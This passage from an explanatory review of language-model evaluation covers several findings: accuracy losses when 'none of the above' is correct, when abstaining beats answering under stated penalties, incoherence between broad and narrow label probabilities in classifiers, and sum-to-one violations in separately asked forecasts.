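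Students have the same difficulty. Tam and colleagues cite a study by DiBattista and colleagues in which students' average scores fell from 61.4% to 41.8% when "none of the above" was the correct answer. That is a loss of about a third, similar to Gemini's, but the comparison is rough because the students answered different questions and started from a much lower score.

Some of the lost points may come from faulty questions. One MMLU question asks for the name of an unborn vertebrate that already has the basic structure of its kind. If the correct answer, "a fetus", is removed, "an embryo" is arguably the best option left, so a model could reasonably choose it. Tam and colleagues used GPT-4o to screen out such questions, and its decisions matched human ones on 72% of a sample.

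The wording of the catch-all option also affects accuracy. When it replaced the correct answer, Llama 8B scored 32.3% with "None of the above" and 13.4% with "Answer not found", while GPT-4o mini scored 47.6% and 37.6%. In the experiment on grade-school maths problems described earlier, *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways* compared "Something else" with "None of the above" as the correct answer to every question. GPT-3.5 chose "Something else" 16.7% of the time and "None of the above" 32.3% of the time. With eleven options instead of five, the wording made almost no difference (11.3% and 12.0%).

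### Four explanations for the drop

Sánchez Salido and colleagues attribute the drop in accuracy largely to memorisation. A model that saw a question during training may recognise the answer without understanding it, but it can't do this when the answer has been removed from the options. If memorisation is the cause, accuracy should fall more on public tests than on private ones, and more in a test's original language than in translation.

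The first prediction barely holds. Models lost an average of 57% of their original accuracy on MMLU in English and 50% on the private entrance exam in Spanish, but the two exams also differ in subject and difficulty. The second prediction fails, because models lost slightly more on the translations than on the originals: 58.4% on MMLU in Spanish against 56.9% in English, and 50.2% on the entrance exam in English against 49.8% in Spanish. The paper's abstract states the opposite. Memorisation may contribute, but it cannot be the main cause of losing half the original accuracy on an exam that no model is likely to have seen.

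The maths problems strengthen the case against memorisation. GPT-3.5's working was entirely correct on 80% of the problems whose answer was "Something else", yet it chose that option on only 17%. Once it had worked out the answer, it only had to notice that the number wasn't listed. Models often picked the listed number closest to their own result instead.

Another possibility is that models choose the option that seems least wrong, without judging whether it is right. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tested this in *LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option* by taking questions that a model had answered correctly in every order of the options and turning each option into a true-or-false question. GPT-4o accepted 95% of the correct options on MMLU but rejected only 73% of the incorrect ones. Llama 3 70B accepted 97% and rejected 42%. Both models often accepted answers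 as true that they had never chosen from the list.

Such errors are nearly enough to explain the failures with a catch-all. If GPT-4o rejected each of three distractors independently with a probability of 0.73, it would reject all three 39% of the time. It chose "None of the above" on 60% of the MMLU questions. For Llama 3 70B, the calculation gives 7% and the observed figure is 23%. Both models did better than their true-or-false answers would predict, so they may not have been biased against catch-alls in particular. GPT-3.5 probably was, because it reached only 24% when the calculation gives 32%.

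(Wang, Zhao and colleagues also report that models were nearly as confident in wrong options as in right ones. But they averaged the confidence in wrong options only over those the model had accepted as true, which pushes the figure up.)

A model may also have learned that "none of the above" is seldom the right answer in exams. If so, changing that expectation should help even without teaching the model more about the subject. *Instruction Boundary* (Ling, Tang and colleagues, 2025) added examples of unusual cases to the prompt, such as questions with no right option. Llama 3.1 8B then recognised 63.3% of questions with no right option, up from 4.7%, while its accuracy on ordinary questions fell only from 55.3% to 50.7%. GPT-4o improved much less, from 28.7% to 34.0%. Kadavath and colleagues' examples may have had no effect because they were randomly chosen questions, in which "none of the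 above" was usually wrong.

Tam and colleagues changed the expectation by fine-tuning Llama 3 8B on questions where the catch-all was sometimes right and sometimes wrong. This raised the model's accuracy from 28.5% to 57.7% when the catch-all was right and lowered it from 64.1% to 54.7% when the catch-all was wrong. If the model had reached 57.7% by switching to the catch-all on randomly chosen questions, its accuracy when the catch-all was wrong would have fallen to about 38%. So the model could tell to some extent when the catch-all was right, although it may have learned some of that skill from the fine-tuning.

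Finally, the task itself may be harder. Someone who doesn't know what Earth's core is made of may still recognise "iron" in a list. If "none of the above" replaces it, they have to rule out basalt, magma and quartz one by one. Someone who can work out the answer before seeing the options doesn't have this problem, so the loss of accuracy should be smaller in subjects with calculated answers. Tam and colleagues found this pattern, with average losses of 18% in college mathematics and 66% in business ethics.

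More tempting wrong options should also make models choose "none of the above" less often, whereas an aversion to that answer would appear with any wrong options. *When Multiple Choices Are Correct* (2026) tested this on Jev and other decision models, using lists where "none of the above" was the only correct answer. When the wrong options were random, the models chose it 93% to 100% of the time. With each question's own wrong options, they chose it 79% to 88% of the time on HotpotQA and only 7% to 37% on a set of cases from the European Court of Human Rights. These models therefore missed "none of the above" because of the wrong options they were given, rather than a general aversion to it.

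In *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026), the language model Qwen2.5 7B chose a correct "None of the Above" on 3.2% of the questions in one dataset and a well-known name on 67.5%. The experiment doesn't separate a tendency to choose well-known names from a tendency to avoid "None of the Above".

### Newer models

In *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, Kim and Jung (2026) removed the correct answer from 1,118 ten-option maths questions and told models to reply ABSTAIN if no option was valid. On questions that a model had solved every time with the correct answer present, Gemini 3.0 Flash still chose a wrong option 9.1% of the time, GPT-5 10.2%, Claude Sonnet 5 19.4%, and the older and smaller GPT-4.1-nano 45.5%.

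The instruction made a large difference. Gemini's error rate was 31.2% when the prompt mentioned only the scoring. The subject probably mattered too, since GPT-5-mini chose a wrong option on 12.8% of the maths questions and on 42.2% of a smaller set of questions from many subjects. That fits the idea that a model can reject the other options more easily when it has calculated the answer.

In this experiment, ABSTAIN covers both "none of the above" and "I don't know", so a model gives the same reply whether it has ruled out all nine options or can't tell which is correct.

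Eltahir and colleagues included both answerable and unanswerable questions, so they could count how often a model replied "none" when a correct option was present and how often it chose an option when none was correct. In their answer-pooling test, five questions shared one list of options, and the researchers deleted the correct answers to two of them. The instructions allowed the reply "none". The researchers also asked the same questions separately, with "none of these" listed as an option.

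| Model | Answered an unanswerable question, pooled | Same, with printed "none" | Declined an answerable question, pooled | Same, with printed "none" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 16.7% | 10.3% | 20.3% | 18.0% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 27.8% | 12.0% | 14.4% | 27.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 69.8% | 24.2% | 4.6% | 16.4% |
| Qwen3 32B | 99.3% | 52.2% | 0.0% | 10.9% |

The second and third models detected missing answers at different rates despite having almost the same accuracy on the answerable pooled questions (75.0% and 75.3%), so accuracy is a weak guide to how often a model detects that the answer is missing. With the printed option, every model in the table detected missing answers more often, but three of the four also declined more questions that did have an answer. The separate lists were much shorter than the pooled ones, which could account for part of the difference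 between their results.

### When "I don't know" is the best reply

Whether a model should abstain depends on what a wrong answer costs. Suppose a right answer scores 1 point, a wrong answer loses c points and "I don't know" scores 0. A model that is right with probability p can expect to score

p − (1 − p)c

by answering. This is more than zero when

p > c / (1 + c).

The next table applies the formula to the model that gives iron a probability of 0.60.

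| Cost of a wrong answer, c | Threshold, c/(1 + c) | Expected score for "iron" | Best reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.60 | iron |
| 1/3 | 0.25 | 0.47 | iron |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.20 | iron |
| 3 | 0.75 | −0.60 | I don't know |
| 9 | 0.90 | −3.00 | I don't know |

If wrong answers carry no penalty, abstaining never raises the expected score. With four options and a penalty of 1/3 point, a blind guess scores zero on average, the same as abstaining. If a right answer scores g points instead of 1 and a wrong answer loses c points, answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only when the probability of being right is above c/(g + c).

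An abstention rate is hard to interpret without knowing the penalty for a wrong answer. Suppose a well-calibrated model answers 100 questions, 40 of them with a confidence of 0.95, 30 with 0.70 and 30 with 0.40. If there is no penalty, it should answer everything. If the penalty is 1 point, it should decline the 30 questions with the lowest confidence, and if the penalty is 3 points, it should decline 60. An abstention rate of 30% is therefore ideal with a 1-point penalty, too high with no penalty and too low with a 3-point penalty. If the prompt doesn't state the penalty, the model has to assume one.

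A tester can still estimate the confidence threshold below which a model seems to abstain. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) fits a curve to the probability of abstaining at each level of confidence, controlling for question difficulty, and finds the point where the model is equally likely to answer or abstain. This estimate doesn't show whether the threshold suits a particular use.

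### Telling the model the penalty

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that ordinary tests reward guessing because they give no credit for admitting uncertainty. They propose stating a confidence threshold t in the prompt, along with a penalty of t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer. This is the formula above, solved for c. (Their example gives a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 0.75, but the formula gives 3.)

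Models don't necessarily follow the best policy even when the penalty for a wrong answer is stated. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) stated penalties from 0.1 to 100 points, which correspond to confidence thresholds from 9% to 99%. Models including GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash still answered almost everything, even on a very hard exam. The researchers then kept only the answers for which the model's stated confidence met the threshold. For penalties of 10 or more on that exam, this raised GPT-5-mini's average score, scaled for the size of the penalty, from −0.54 to −0.09. All ten models improved, but their stated confidence was too high for the rule to work well, and they all still scored below the zero they would have earned by declining every question.

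*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) separated the effect of the penalty from the effect of mentioning abstention, using short-answer questions and 12 versions of small open models. Under the stated scoring rule with a threshold of 0.75, the models abstained on 20% of questions. Adding the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'" raised this to 91%. With that line included, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points.

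The last result could be misleading on its own, because abstention had little room to rise above 91%. But without the extra line, abstention had plenty of room to rise, and the higher threshold lowered it by 5.5 points. A tester who saw only the jump from 20% to 91% might have concluded that the models were adjusting to the penalty, when they were responding to the wording.

Larger models may do better. Moon reports that four frontier models in a case study by Kalai and colleagues abstained more as the threshold rose, but at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9 all four scored worse than a model that always abstains.

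Kim and Jung also varied the penalty for a wrong answer from 0.5 to 2 points, with 4 points for a right answer, and GPT-5-mini's error rate stayed at about 13%. This is weaker evidence that models ignore penalties, because the error rate could stay the same even if a model took them into account. The confidence needed to justify answering rises only from 11% to 33% over this range. At every penalty, a model should abstain if it has noticed that the right answer is missing, and answer if it is 50% sure of a wrong option.

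A model trained to respond to the threshold can still respond in the wrong direction. Moon trained OLMo 3 7B to abstain correctly at thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9. The model then answered 31% of questions at 0.5 but only 17% at 0.3, where it should have answered more. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) proposes a training method for this problem, after an earlier method failed to produce different behaviour for different targets.

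*The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) recommends reporting scores at a range of thresholds. A model's answers are better than abstaining on every question exactly when its accuracy on the questions it answers exceeds the threshold. If the model in the example above declined 30 of its 100 questions, it would get about 59 of the other 70 right, or 84%. It would be worth consulting if the penalty for an error were 3 points, but worse than no answer if the penalty were 9.

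## Splitting a label set into broad and narrow categories

Merging two options can change a model's answer even when its probabilities are consistent. Suppose a shop uses a model to sort customers' messages, and for one message the model gives "refund" a probability of 0.40, "late delivery" 0.35 and "lost parcel" 0.25, so its answer is "refund". If the shop merges the last two labels into "delivery problem", that category gets 0.60 and becomes the answer. Each answer is the best guess for its own list. If the model is well calibrated, the first is right for about 40% of such messages and the second for about 60%. The switch can only happen when the leading option has no more than half the probability, because otherwise the other options can't overtake it even together.

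A changed answer is therefore not enough to show that a model contradicts itself. Probability theory provides two better checks:

P(category) = the sum of P(label) over the labels in the category

P(label) = P(category) × P(label given the category)

In the example, "delivery problem" must have a probability of 0.35 + 0.25 = 0.60. If the shop tells the model that the message is about a delivery problem, the probability of "late delivery" should be 0.35/0.60, or about 0.583. Multiplying this by 0.60 gives the original 0.35.

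A program that works through categories can choose its final label in two ways. A staged program picks the most probable category and then the most probable label within it. Here it would pick "delivery problem" and then "late delivery", although "refund" is more probable. A program can instead multiply each category's probability by the probability of each label within it, and pick the label with the largest product, which here is "refund". With a coherent model, this second method always gives the same answer as choosing directly from the full list, while the staged method may not.

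### Three ways of asking about 2,500 texts

Joy (2026), in *Do System One Decisions Add Up?*, applied both checks to Jev and Laya, the two decision models from the experiments on added options. ("System One" is the name that Jev's maker uses for models that return structured decisions instead of text, as Almeida explains in *Introducing System One Models and Jev* (2026).) The texts came from three existing datasets whose labels already had two levels:

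- TREC: 500 factual questions, sorted by the type of answer they call for, with 6 broad categories and 50 narrow labels.
- CLINC150: 1,000 requests to a digital assistant, with 10 broad categories and 150 narrow labels.
- MASSIVE: 1,000 further requests of this kind, with 18 broad categories and 60 narrow labels.

For each text, Joy asked the model to choose among all the narrow labels, then among the broad categories. Joy also asked the model to assume each broad category in turn was correct and choose among the labels inside that category. Each CLINC150 request therefore took 12 questions, and the whole experiment took 36,000 questions per model.

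Joy measured disagreement using total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. If the shop's model gave "refund" and "delivery problem" 0.50 each when asked directly, instead of the 0.40 and 0.60 implied by the narrow labels, the total variation would be (0.10 + 0.10)/2 = 0.10. This means that 0.10 of the probability would have to move from one label to the other to make the two sets equal. Total variation ranges from 0, when the sets are identical, to 1, when no label has a nonzero probability in both.

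One TREC question asks how far the service line is from the net in tennis. The correct label is "distance", in the category "numeric". When Jev chose among all 50 labels, it gave "distance" a probability of 0.83 and the other numeric labels 0. When it chose among the six categories, it gave "numeric" only 0.71. The total variation between its six category probabilities and those found by summing the 50 label probabilities within each category was 0.17. Given the numeric category, Jev gave "distance" a probability of 1.00, so the probability of "distance" rebuilt from the two steps was 0.71 × 1.00 = 0.71.

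Joy selected this question as an extreme case, in which Laya's direct and category answers disagreed almost completely. Asked directly, Laya assigned a probability of 0.94 to "sport" and 0.003 to all the numeric labels combined. Asked for the category, it assigned 0.97 to "numeric". The total variation was 0.97, and rebuilding the answer raised the probability of "distance" from 0.0001 to 0.95.

The next table gives the average total variation between the two sets of category probabilities and the accuracy of the narrow labels chosen each way.

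| Dataset | Model | Total variation | Direct | Staged | Rebuilt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC | Jev | 0.219 | 72.2% | 57.0% | 60.4% |
| TREC | Laya | 0.424 | 28.8% | 33.4% | 34.4% |
| CLINC150 | Jev | 0.349 | 91.0% | 64.6% | 68.1% |
| CLINC150 | Laya | 0.587 | 23.1% | 33.9% | 44.4% |
| MASSIVE | Jev | 0.257 | 83.3% | 65.9% | 66.9% |
| MASSIVE | Laya | 0.689 | 23.8% | 32.9% | 33.0% |

Both models failed the first check by a wide margin. On CLINC150, about a third of Jev's probability would have to move between categories to make its answers agree. Total variation over the narrow labels is at least as large, because differences between labels in the same category can cancel when the tester adds them up.

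For the second check, Joy compared the direct and rebuilt probabilities of the correct label. They differed by an average of 0.21 to 0.31 for Jev and 0.22 to 0.30 for Laya. The two models look much more alike on this measure, probably because Laya often gives the correct label very little probability in either version.

Rebuilding the answers lowered Jev's accuracy on CLINC150 by 22.9 points (95% interval 20.9 to 24.9) and raised Laya's by 21.3 points (18.0 to 24.5). Each model's accuracy moved in the same direction on the other two datasets as it had on CLINC150. So disagreement between the two sets of probabilities doesn't show which set is better. According to *Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026), the company behind Jev notes in its documentation that answers to separate questions need not agree in this way.

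### Jev's trouble with the broad question

Almost all of Jev's loss on CLINC150 came from choosing the wrong broad category. It picked the right one for only 68.3% of the requests, but when it did, it picked the right narrow label 94.6% of the time.

Yet Jev evidently had the information it needed to choose the category, because it found the right one much more often when it chose among 150 narrow labels than when it chose among the ten categories. A correct narrow label always belongs to the correct category, so Jev's direct answers put at least 91.0% of the requests in the right category. Jev picked the wrong category for 317 requests but the wrong label directly for only 90, so for at least 227 requests it chose the right label in one question and the wrong category in the other.

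*Same Place, Different Answer* (2026) describes a similar result by Wolf and colleagues, who had language models estimate figures for whole populations and for the groups within them. Combined group estimates often matched reference data better than direct estimates for the whole population.

### The electricity bill

CLINC150 includes the request "can you help me pay my electricity bill". When Jev chose among all 150 labels, it gave the correct one, "pay bill", a probability of 1.00. The dataset files this label under "banking", but when Jev chose among the broad categories, it favoured "utility" and gave "banking" a probability of zero (rounded to two decimals). Multiplying by zero removed "pay bill" from the rebuilt list, and "calculator" became the top label.

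Several category names in CLINC150 give little indication of the requests they cover. "Utility" means something closer to "handy tools" than to an electricity company. *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction* (Larson, Mahendran and colleagues, 2019), which introduced the dataset, illustrates the category with a request to send a text message. A request to clear a to-do list belongs to "home", and a request to switch the language to German belongs to "meta".

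Both of Joy's checks assume that a category means exactly the set of labels filed under it. But the broad question listed only the ten category names, so the model had to guess what each contained. If Jev took "utility" in its everyday sense, its two answers were about different things and need not contradict each other. A person could be sure that the request is about paying a bill and still file it under "utility". Zero for "banking" looks too low on any reading, since paying a bill is related to banking, so ambiguity may not explain the whole error.

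The other datasets contain similar cases. In MASSIVE, a request to open an audiobook belongs to the category "play", but Jev put it under "audio", and the rebuilt answer became a label about volume settings. Jev made this mistake 11 times in its rebuilt answers. Joy chose the individual examples for their large changes in probability, so they don't show how many of the mismatches on CLINC150, of which there were at least 227, came from ambiguous names.

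A tester could check whether the category's name caused the disagreement by listing each category's labels in the broad question. If "utility" were explained as "send a text, use a calculator" and so on, and Jev still chose it for the electricity bill, the disagreement would be much harder to blame on the name. But adding an explanation doesn't always work. *Type-Safe Is Not Error-Free* (Sun, Shi and colleagues, 2026) gave Jev and Laya options that each had a name and a written definition, then swapped the two definitions. A model that followed the definitions would have chosen the same definition under its new name.

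When the names were "yes" and "no", the swap changed which definition Jev chose on 32.5% of questions and which one Laya chose on 76.9%. When the names were "0" and "1", it changed their choices on only 2.1% and 6.5%. A familiar word can therefore override the definition next to it. Joy's categories had neutral codes such as "L005" as names and the category word as the definition. A tester could replace the word "utility" with a list of the category's contents, and no misleading word would remain.

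### Order, list length and rescaling

The questions in Joy's experiment had differently worded instructions and lists of different lengths, and Joy shuffled each list separately. Any of these differences could make the probabilities disagree, even if the category names were perfectly clear.

Joy tested the effect of label order on 30 texts from each dataset, using four additional orders. Reordering the full list of narrow labels changed Jev's direct answer in 20.0% of comparisons on TREC and 5.8% on each of the other datasets. For Laya, the figures were 62.5% on TREC, 61.7% on CLINC150 and 76.7% on MASSIVE. Repeating the same requests changed Jev's direct answer in only one of 180 comparisons. Joy didn't repeat requests to Laya.

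Order effects are probably too small to explain all of the disagreement between Jev's direct and rebuilt category probabilities on CLINC150. Reordering moved the direct probabilities by an average total variation of 0.062 and the rebuilt ones by 0.150. These sum to 0.212, well below the disagreement of 0.349. The same is true on MASSIVE, but on TREC the sum is larger than the disagreement. For Laya on CLINC150, reordering moved the direct probabilities by 0.554, nearly as much as the disagreement of 0.587, so its apparent incoherence could be mostly sensitivity to order.

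Averaging each question over several option orders before applying the checks would reduce this problem, and a model unaffected by option order would avoid it. *Maya a1* describes a retrained version of Laya in which all the options share the same positions and can't influence one another. Reordering the options changed its answer on 0.5% of questions, compared with 25.8% for the original, although these questions had at most 12 options.

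Laya also rescales its probabilities according to the number of options, using the temperature described earlier. The temperature is 1.76 for three to five options, 1.00 for six to ten, and 0.5 for eleven or more. The stored value for the longest lists is about 0.10, but the software raises it to its minimum of 0.5. A difference in scores that gives odds of 3 to 1 between two options in a list of ten therefore gives odds of 9 to 1 in a list of eleven.

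This rescaling makes Laya's probabilities differ between the two questions even if its underlying scores are consistent. Suppose only two CLINC150 labels are plausible for a request, and they belong to different categories. If the gap between the two labels' scores is the same as the gap between their categories' scores, Laya might give the categories 0.75 and 0.25 in the list of ten, but the labels 0.90 and 0.10 in the list of 150. The total variation would be 0.15, all of it from the temperature.

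But the temperature can't explain why staged answers were more accurate than direct ones, by 10.8 points for Laya on CLINC150. A staged program uses only the top option from each list, and dividing every score in a list by the same number doesn't change which option is on top. The further rise from 33.9% to 44.4% with rebuilding could depend partly on the temperature, because rebuilding compares probabilities from different lists.

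Laya's gain more likely came from the shorter lists. A list of 150 labels doesn't fit within Laya's default input limit, so Joy raised the limit, and Laya's documentation warns about long lists. In one case, Laya's direct answer classified a request to transfer seventy dollars as a greeting. Once Joy divided the labels into ten lists of fifteen, the rebuilt answer was correct, with a probability of 0.997. Lin and colleagues likewise raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy by splitting a long list into small groups. A useful control would divide the 150 labels into random groups of fifteen and have Laya compare the winners. If that helped as much, the gain would have little to do with the categories' meaning.

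The neutral codes may have lowered Laya's accuracy in every version of the question. When Sun and colleagues replaced the option names with letters but kept the definitions, Laya's accuracy on 683 questions with three to sixteen options fell from 56.4% to 27.8%. Joy's definitions contained the original label words, so the loss there may have been smaller.

Unclear label names caused errors on TREC too. Joy kept the dataset's abbreviations, such as "Entity: cremat". Laya chose the right broad category for 89.2% of the questions, more often than Jev, but within the right category it found the right label only 37.4% of the time. It also often confused "def" (questions that ask for a definition) with "desc" (other descriptions). Rebuilding raised Laya's overall accuracy on TREC but increased this error from 49 cases to 94.

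### More accurate answers with worse calibration

On MASSIVE, rebuilding raised Laya's accuracy from 23.8% to 33.0% but also raised its expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.046 to 0.124. The direct answers had a low ECE because Laya's confidence in them was about as low as their accuracy. They would still have served a user poorly, since about three in four were wrong.

The broad question is the most likely source of the worse calibration. Laya's ECE when choosing among MASSIVE's 18 categories was 0.258, compared with 0.105 for CLINC150's ten categories and 0.033 for TREC's six. Rebuilding multiplies each label's probability by its category's probability, so errors in the category probabilities can carry over to the labels. MASSIVE is also the only one of the three datasets with enough categories to trigger the temperature of 0.5 in the broad question. That temperature may have made Laya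 overconfident there, but Joy didn't vary it separately.

When Laya's accuracy rose, its calibration sometimes worsened and sometimes improved. On CLINC150, rebuilding halved its ECE from 0.160 to 0.080. Calibration changed in the same directions when Joy used 10 or 20 confidence bins instead of 15.

Jev's results show the risk of relying on calibration alone. Rebuilding lowered its accuracy on CLINC150 by 22.9 points but raised its ECE only from 0.020 to 0.048, because its confidence fell along with its accuracy. Its Brier score worsened far more, from 0.136 to 0.440.

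### Staged classification with a general model

The effect of categories varies between datasets for a general language model, as it does for Jev and Laya, which are unusual systems. *Hierarchical Text Classification Using Black Box Large Language Models* (Yoshimura and Kashima, 2025) used GPT-4o mini to classify 1,800 abstracts of scientific papers and 1,800 Amazon product reviews. The papers had 136 narrow labels in seven fields. The reviews had three levels of labels, with 309 at the narrowest level.

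In one version, the model chose directly among the narrowest labels. In another, it chose in stages, starting with the broadest categories. In a third, it chose from a single list that gave each label's full path, such as "Medical Sciences > Alzheimer's Disease". The table gives the accuracy on the narrowest labels when the prompt contained no worked examples.

| Method | Papers | Reviews |
|---|---|---|
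| Direct | 39.3% | 25.7% |
| Staged | 40.5% | 43.6% |
| Single list with full paths | 40.1% | 49.1% |

The differences for the papers are about as small as sampling noise. For the reviews, staging raised accuracy by 18 points, but the list with full paths raised it more. That list had the longest prompts of the three, so a shorter list can't explain its advantage. The broader names probably clarified labels that were unclear on their own.

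As with Jev, the broad question was sometimes the harder one. For the papers, the model chose the right field 61.6% of the time in the first stage, while its direct choice of a narrow label implied the right field 67.7% of the time. The first stage was more accurate for the reviews, where the model chose the right category 84.7% of the time, compared with 63.7% for the category implied by its direct choice.

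## Splitting an event into separately asked questions

A tester can also ask a separate yes/no question about each possible outcome, so that the model never chooses between them. If exactly one outcome will happen, the probabilities should add up to 1. The softmax or the normalisation guarantees this for a closed set of labels, but nothing guarantees it for separate questions. Forecasting tests often use separate questions, as do software agents that divide a problem among several calls to a model.

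### How people judge an event and its parts

Psychologists found inconsistencies of this kind in people long before anyone tested language models. Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, asked students to estimate the probability that a randomly chosen death in the United States had a particular cause. The average estimate for "natural causes" was 58%. The averages for heart disease, cancer and other natural causes were 22%, 18% and 33%, which add up to 73%. (More than 90% of deaths were in fact natural, so the parts gave the better estimate here.)

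Under Tversky and Koehler's theory, people judge descriptions of events. Each description has a degree of support, s, which reflects the evidence that comes to mind for it, and the probability of A rather than B is

s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)).

This looks like Luce's rule with support in place of weights, except that two descriptions of the same event can have different support. "Heart disease" and "cancer" bring to mind cases that "natural causes" does not, so the parts usually have more support in total than the whole.

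Separate yes/no questions make this worse, because each one names a single outcome and groups the rest together as "something else". Suppose four outcomes are equally plausible and each has a support of 1 when named. If one question names all four, each gets a probability of 0.25. But if each is asked about separately, and "something else" has a support of only 1.5 instead of 3, each gets 1/2.5, or 0.40, and the four answers add up to 1.60. When there are only two possible outcomes, "something else" is a single outcome, and the theory predicts that the two answers add up to 1.

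Naming parts of an event can also lower its judged probability. Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues (2004), in *Typical Versus Atypical Unpacking and Superadditive Probability Judgment*, found that people judged death from "pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis or any other disease" less likely than death from "disease". The named diseases are fairly unlikely causes, and they seem to draw attention away from more common ones.

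People also shift their probability estimates towards an equal share for each listed category. Fox and Clemen (2005) called this partition dependence in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*. In five studies the bias was smaller for people who knew more about the subject, but leading experts in decision analysis showed it too.

*Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty* (Fox and Rottenstreich, 2003) reported an earlier experiment that produced the effect by changing only the wording of a question. In one version, people judged the probability that Sunday would be hotter than any other day next week. This wording suggests two possibilities, and an equal split gives each 1/2. In the other version, people judged the probability that the hottest day of the week would be Sunday, which suggests seven possibilities with an equal share of 1/7 each. People's answers leaned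 towards 1/2 in the first version and towards 1/7 in the second.

A simple formula for this bias is

judged probability = w/n + (1 − w) × belief,

where n is the number of categories and w is the weight of the equal share. Someone who believes that Sunday has a 10% chance, with a w of 0.3, would answer 22% to the first version and 11% to the second.

### Early tests on language models

Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two Llama 2 models about 24 pairs of events, such as rain and cold on a random day in England. They combined the separate answers into sums that should equal zero, for example

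P(A) + P(B and not A) − P(A or B) = 0.

The models' errors followed the human pattern. Sums with equal numbers of added and subtracted terms were close to zero on average, while sums with more added terms were too high. In the example, the two parts together therefore received more probability than the whole. The larger model in each family was more consistent, but no model was fully coherent.

To explain the pattern, Zhu and Griffiths borrow a theory of human judgment in which someone imagines N cases, counts those in which the event happens, and blends the count with a mild prior expectation of 50%. If the underlying probability is θ and the prior counts as β extra cases on each side, the average answer is

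(Nθ + β) / (N + 2β).

With N = 8 and β = 1, an outcome with a probability of 0.25 gets an answer of 0.30, so the answers for four such outcomes add up to 1.20. The equal-share formula for two categories gives the same answers when w = 0.2. A rival theory, in which random errors distort the count, fits the models' answers about equally well.

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka et al., 2025) turned such tests into an automated benchmark for predictions about future events. The benchmark measures inconsistency by the profit a trader could make from it. If a model gives both the Democrats and the Republicans a 60% chance of winning an election, a trader can sell it two bets for 60 cents each, one on each party, that pay $1 if that party wins. The trader collects $1.20 and pays out at most $1.00. More consistent forecasters also tended to be more accurate.

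### Four probabilities that add up to 2.50

*Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent* (Kotawala, 2026) studied what happens when an agent divides a forecast among several models. One forecast was about which sector would produce the largest US stock market launch by an AI startup in 2026: infrastructure, model developers, applications or something else. Four models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B, each answered a yes/no question about a different sector. They gave one sector a probability of 0.39 and the other three more than 0.5 each, for a total of 2.50.

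That was the most inconsistent of 100 forecasts. The table compares it with some of the others.

| Forecast for 2026 | Separate probabilities | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Largest AI startup launch, by sector | 0.39 and three above 0.5 | 2.50 |
| State of enforcement of the EU's AI Act | 0.30, 0.74, 0.73 | 1.78 |
| League of the World Series winner | 0.53, 0.51 | 1.03 |
| Setting of the Pulitzer-winning novel | 0.72, 0.25, 0.03 | 1.00 |
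| Emergency declarations by the World Health Organization | 0.16, 0.44, 0.11 | 0.71 |

A pull towards 50% explains some of this. It leaves the total for two outcomes at 1, and the baseball forecast and two others about sports leagues or conferences came within 0.07 of that. But if the underlying probabilities add up to 1, this pull can raise the total to at most 1.5 for three outcomes and 2 for four. The forecasts about startups and the AI Act exceeded these limits, so the models must also have given too much probability to whichever outcome the question named, as support theory would suggest, or differed in which outcome they rated likely.

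Giving each model more evidence about its own outcome did not fix the inconsistency. Kotawala repeated 30 of the forecasts with web search results in the prompts, and 20 of them stayed as inconsistent or became more so. The worst case was a forecast of world population in mid-2027, divided into three ranges. The search results for every model included UN estimates of about 8.1 to 8.2 billion. Each model gave the range it was asked about a probability of around 0.7, and the sum of the three probabilities rose from about 1.25 to 2.22.

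Showing the models the alternatives helped much more. Kotawala measures inconsistency as the distance from the stated probabilities to the nearest set that adds up to 1. For n outcomes this is usually

|total − 1| / √n,

so the startup forecast has a distance of 1.50/2 = 0.75. Across all 100 forecasts, the average distance was 0.235 when each model saw only its own outcome and 0.090 when it also saw a list of the others. For a forecast with three outcomes, these distances correspond to totals that are off by 0.41 and 0.16. Adding an explanation that the probabilities must sum to 1 reduced the average only to 0.081, which could be chance.

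Partition dependence would predict this improvement, because the list replaces a choice between yes and no with a choice among n outcomes. But adding the list and the explanation made 18 of the 100 forecasts less consistent, mostly political and economic ones whose separate probabilities had already added up to nearly 1.

Some of the inconsistency is disagreement between models, because different models answered different parts. In a related experiment, Kotawala replaced the panel with four runs of Claude Haiku 4.5, and 22% to 60% of the inconsistency remained, depending on the logical relation between the questions. A stronger panel, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, reduced the average distance from 0.118 to 0.072. However, Kotawala had corrected each model's own probabilities before combining them, so this reduction is weak evidence of whether a stronger model contradicts itself less.

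### Separate conversations and a single dialogue

Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, compared separate questions with questions in a single dialogue, using the same model for all of them. They took forecasting questions about politics, business and other subjects and wrote 30 groups of related questions, ten for each of three rules:

- An event and its opposite should have probabilities that add up to 1.
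- A stricter version of an event should not be more probable than a looser one. Each of these groups had six thresholds, such as six possible levels for a share price.
- Two wordings of the same event should have the same probability.

Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 2.5 32B answered the questions under two conditions. In one, every question started a new conversation. In the other, the model answered the questions one after another, with its earlier answers in context.

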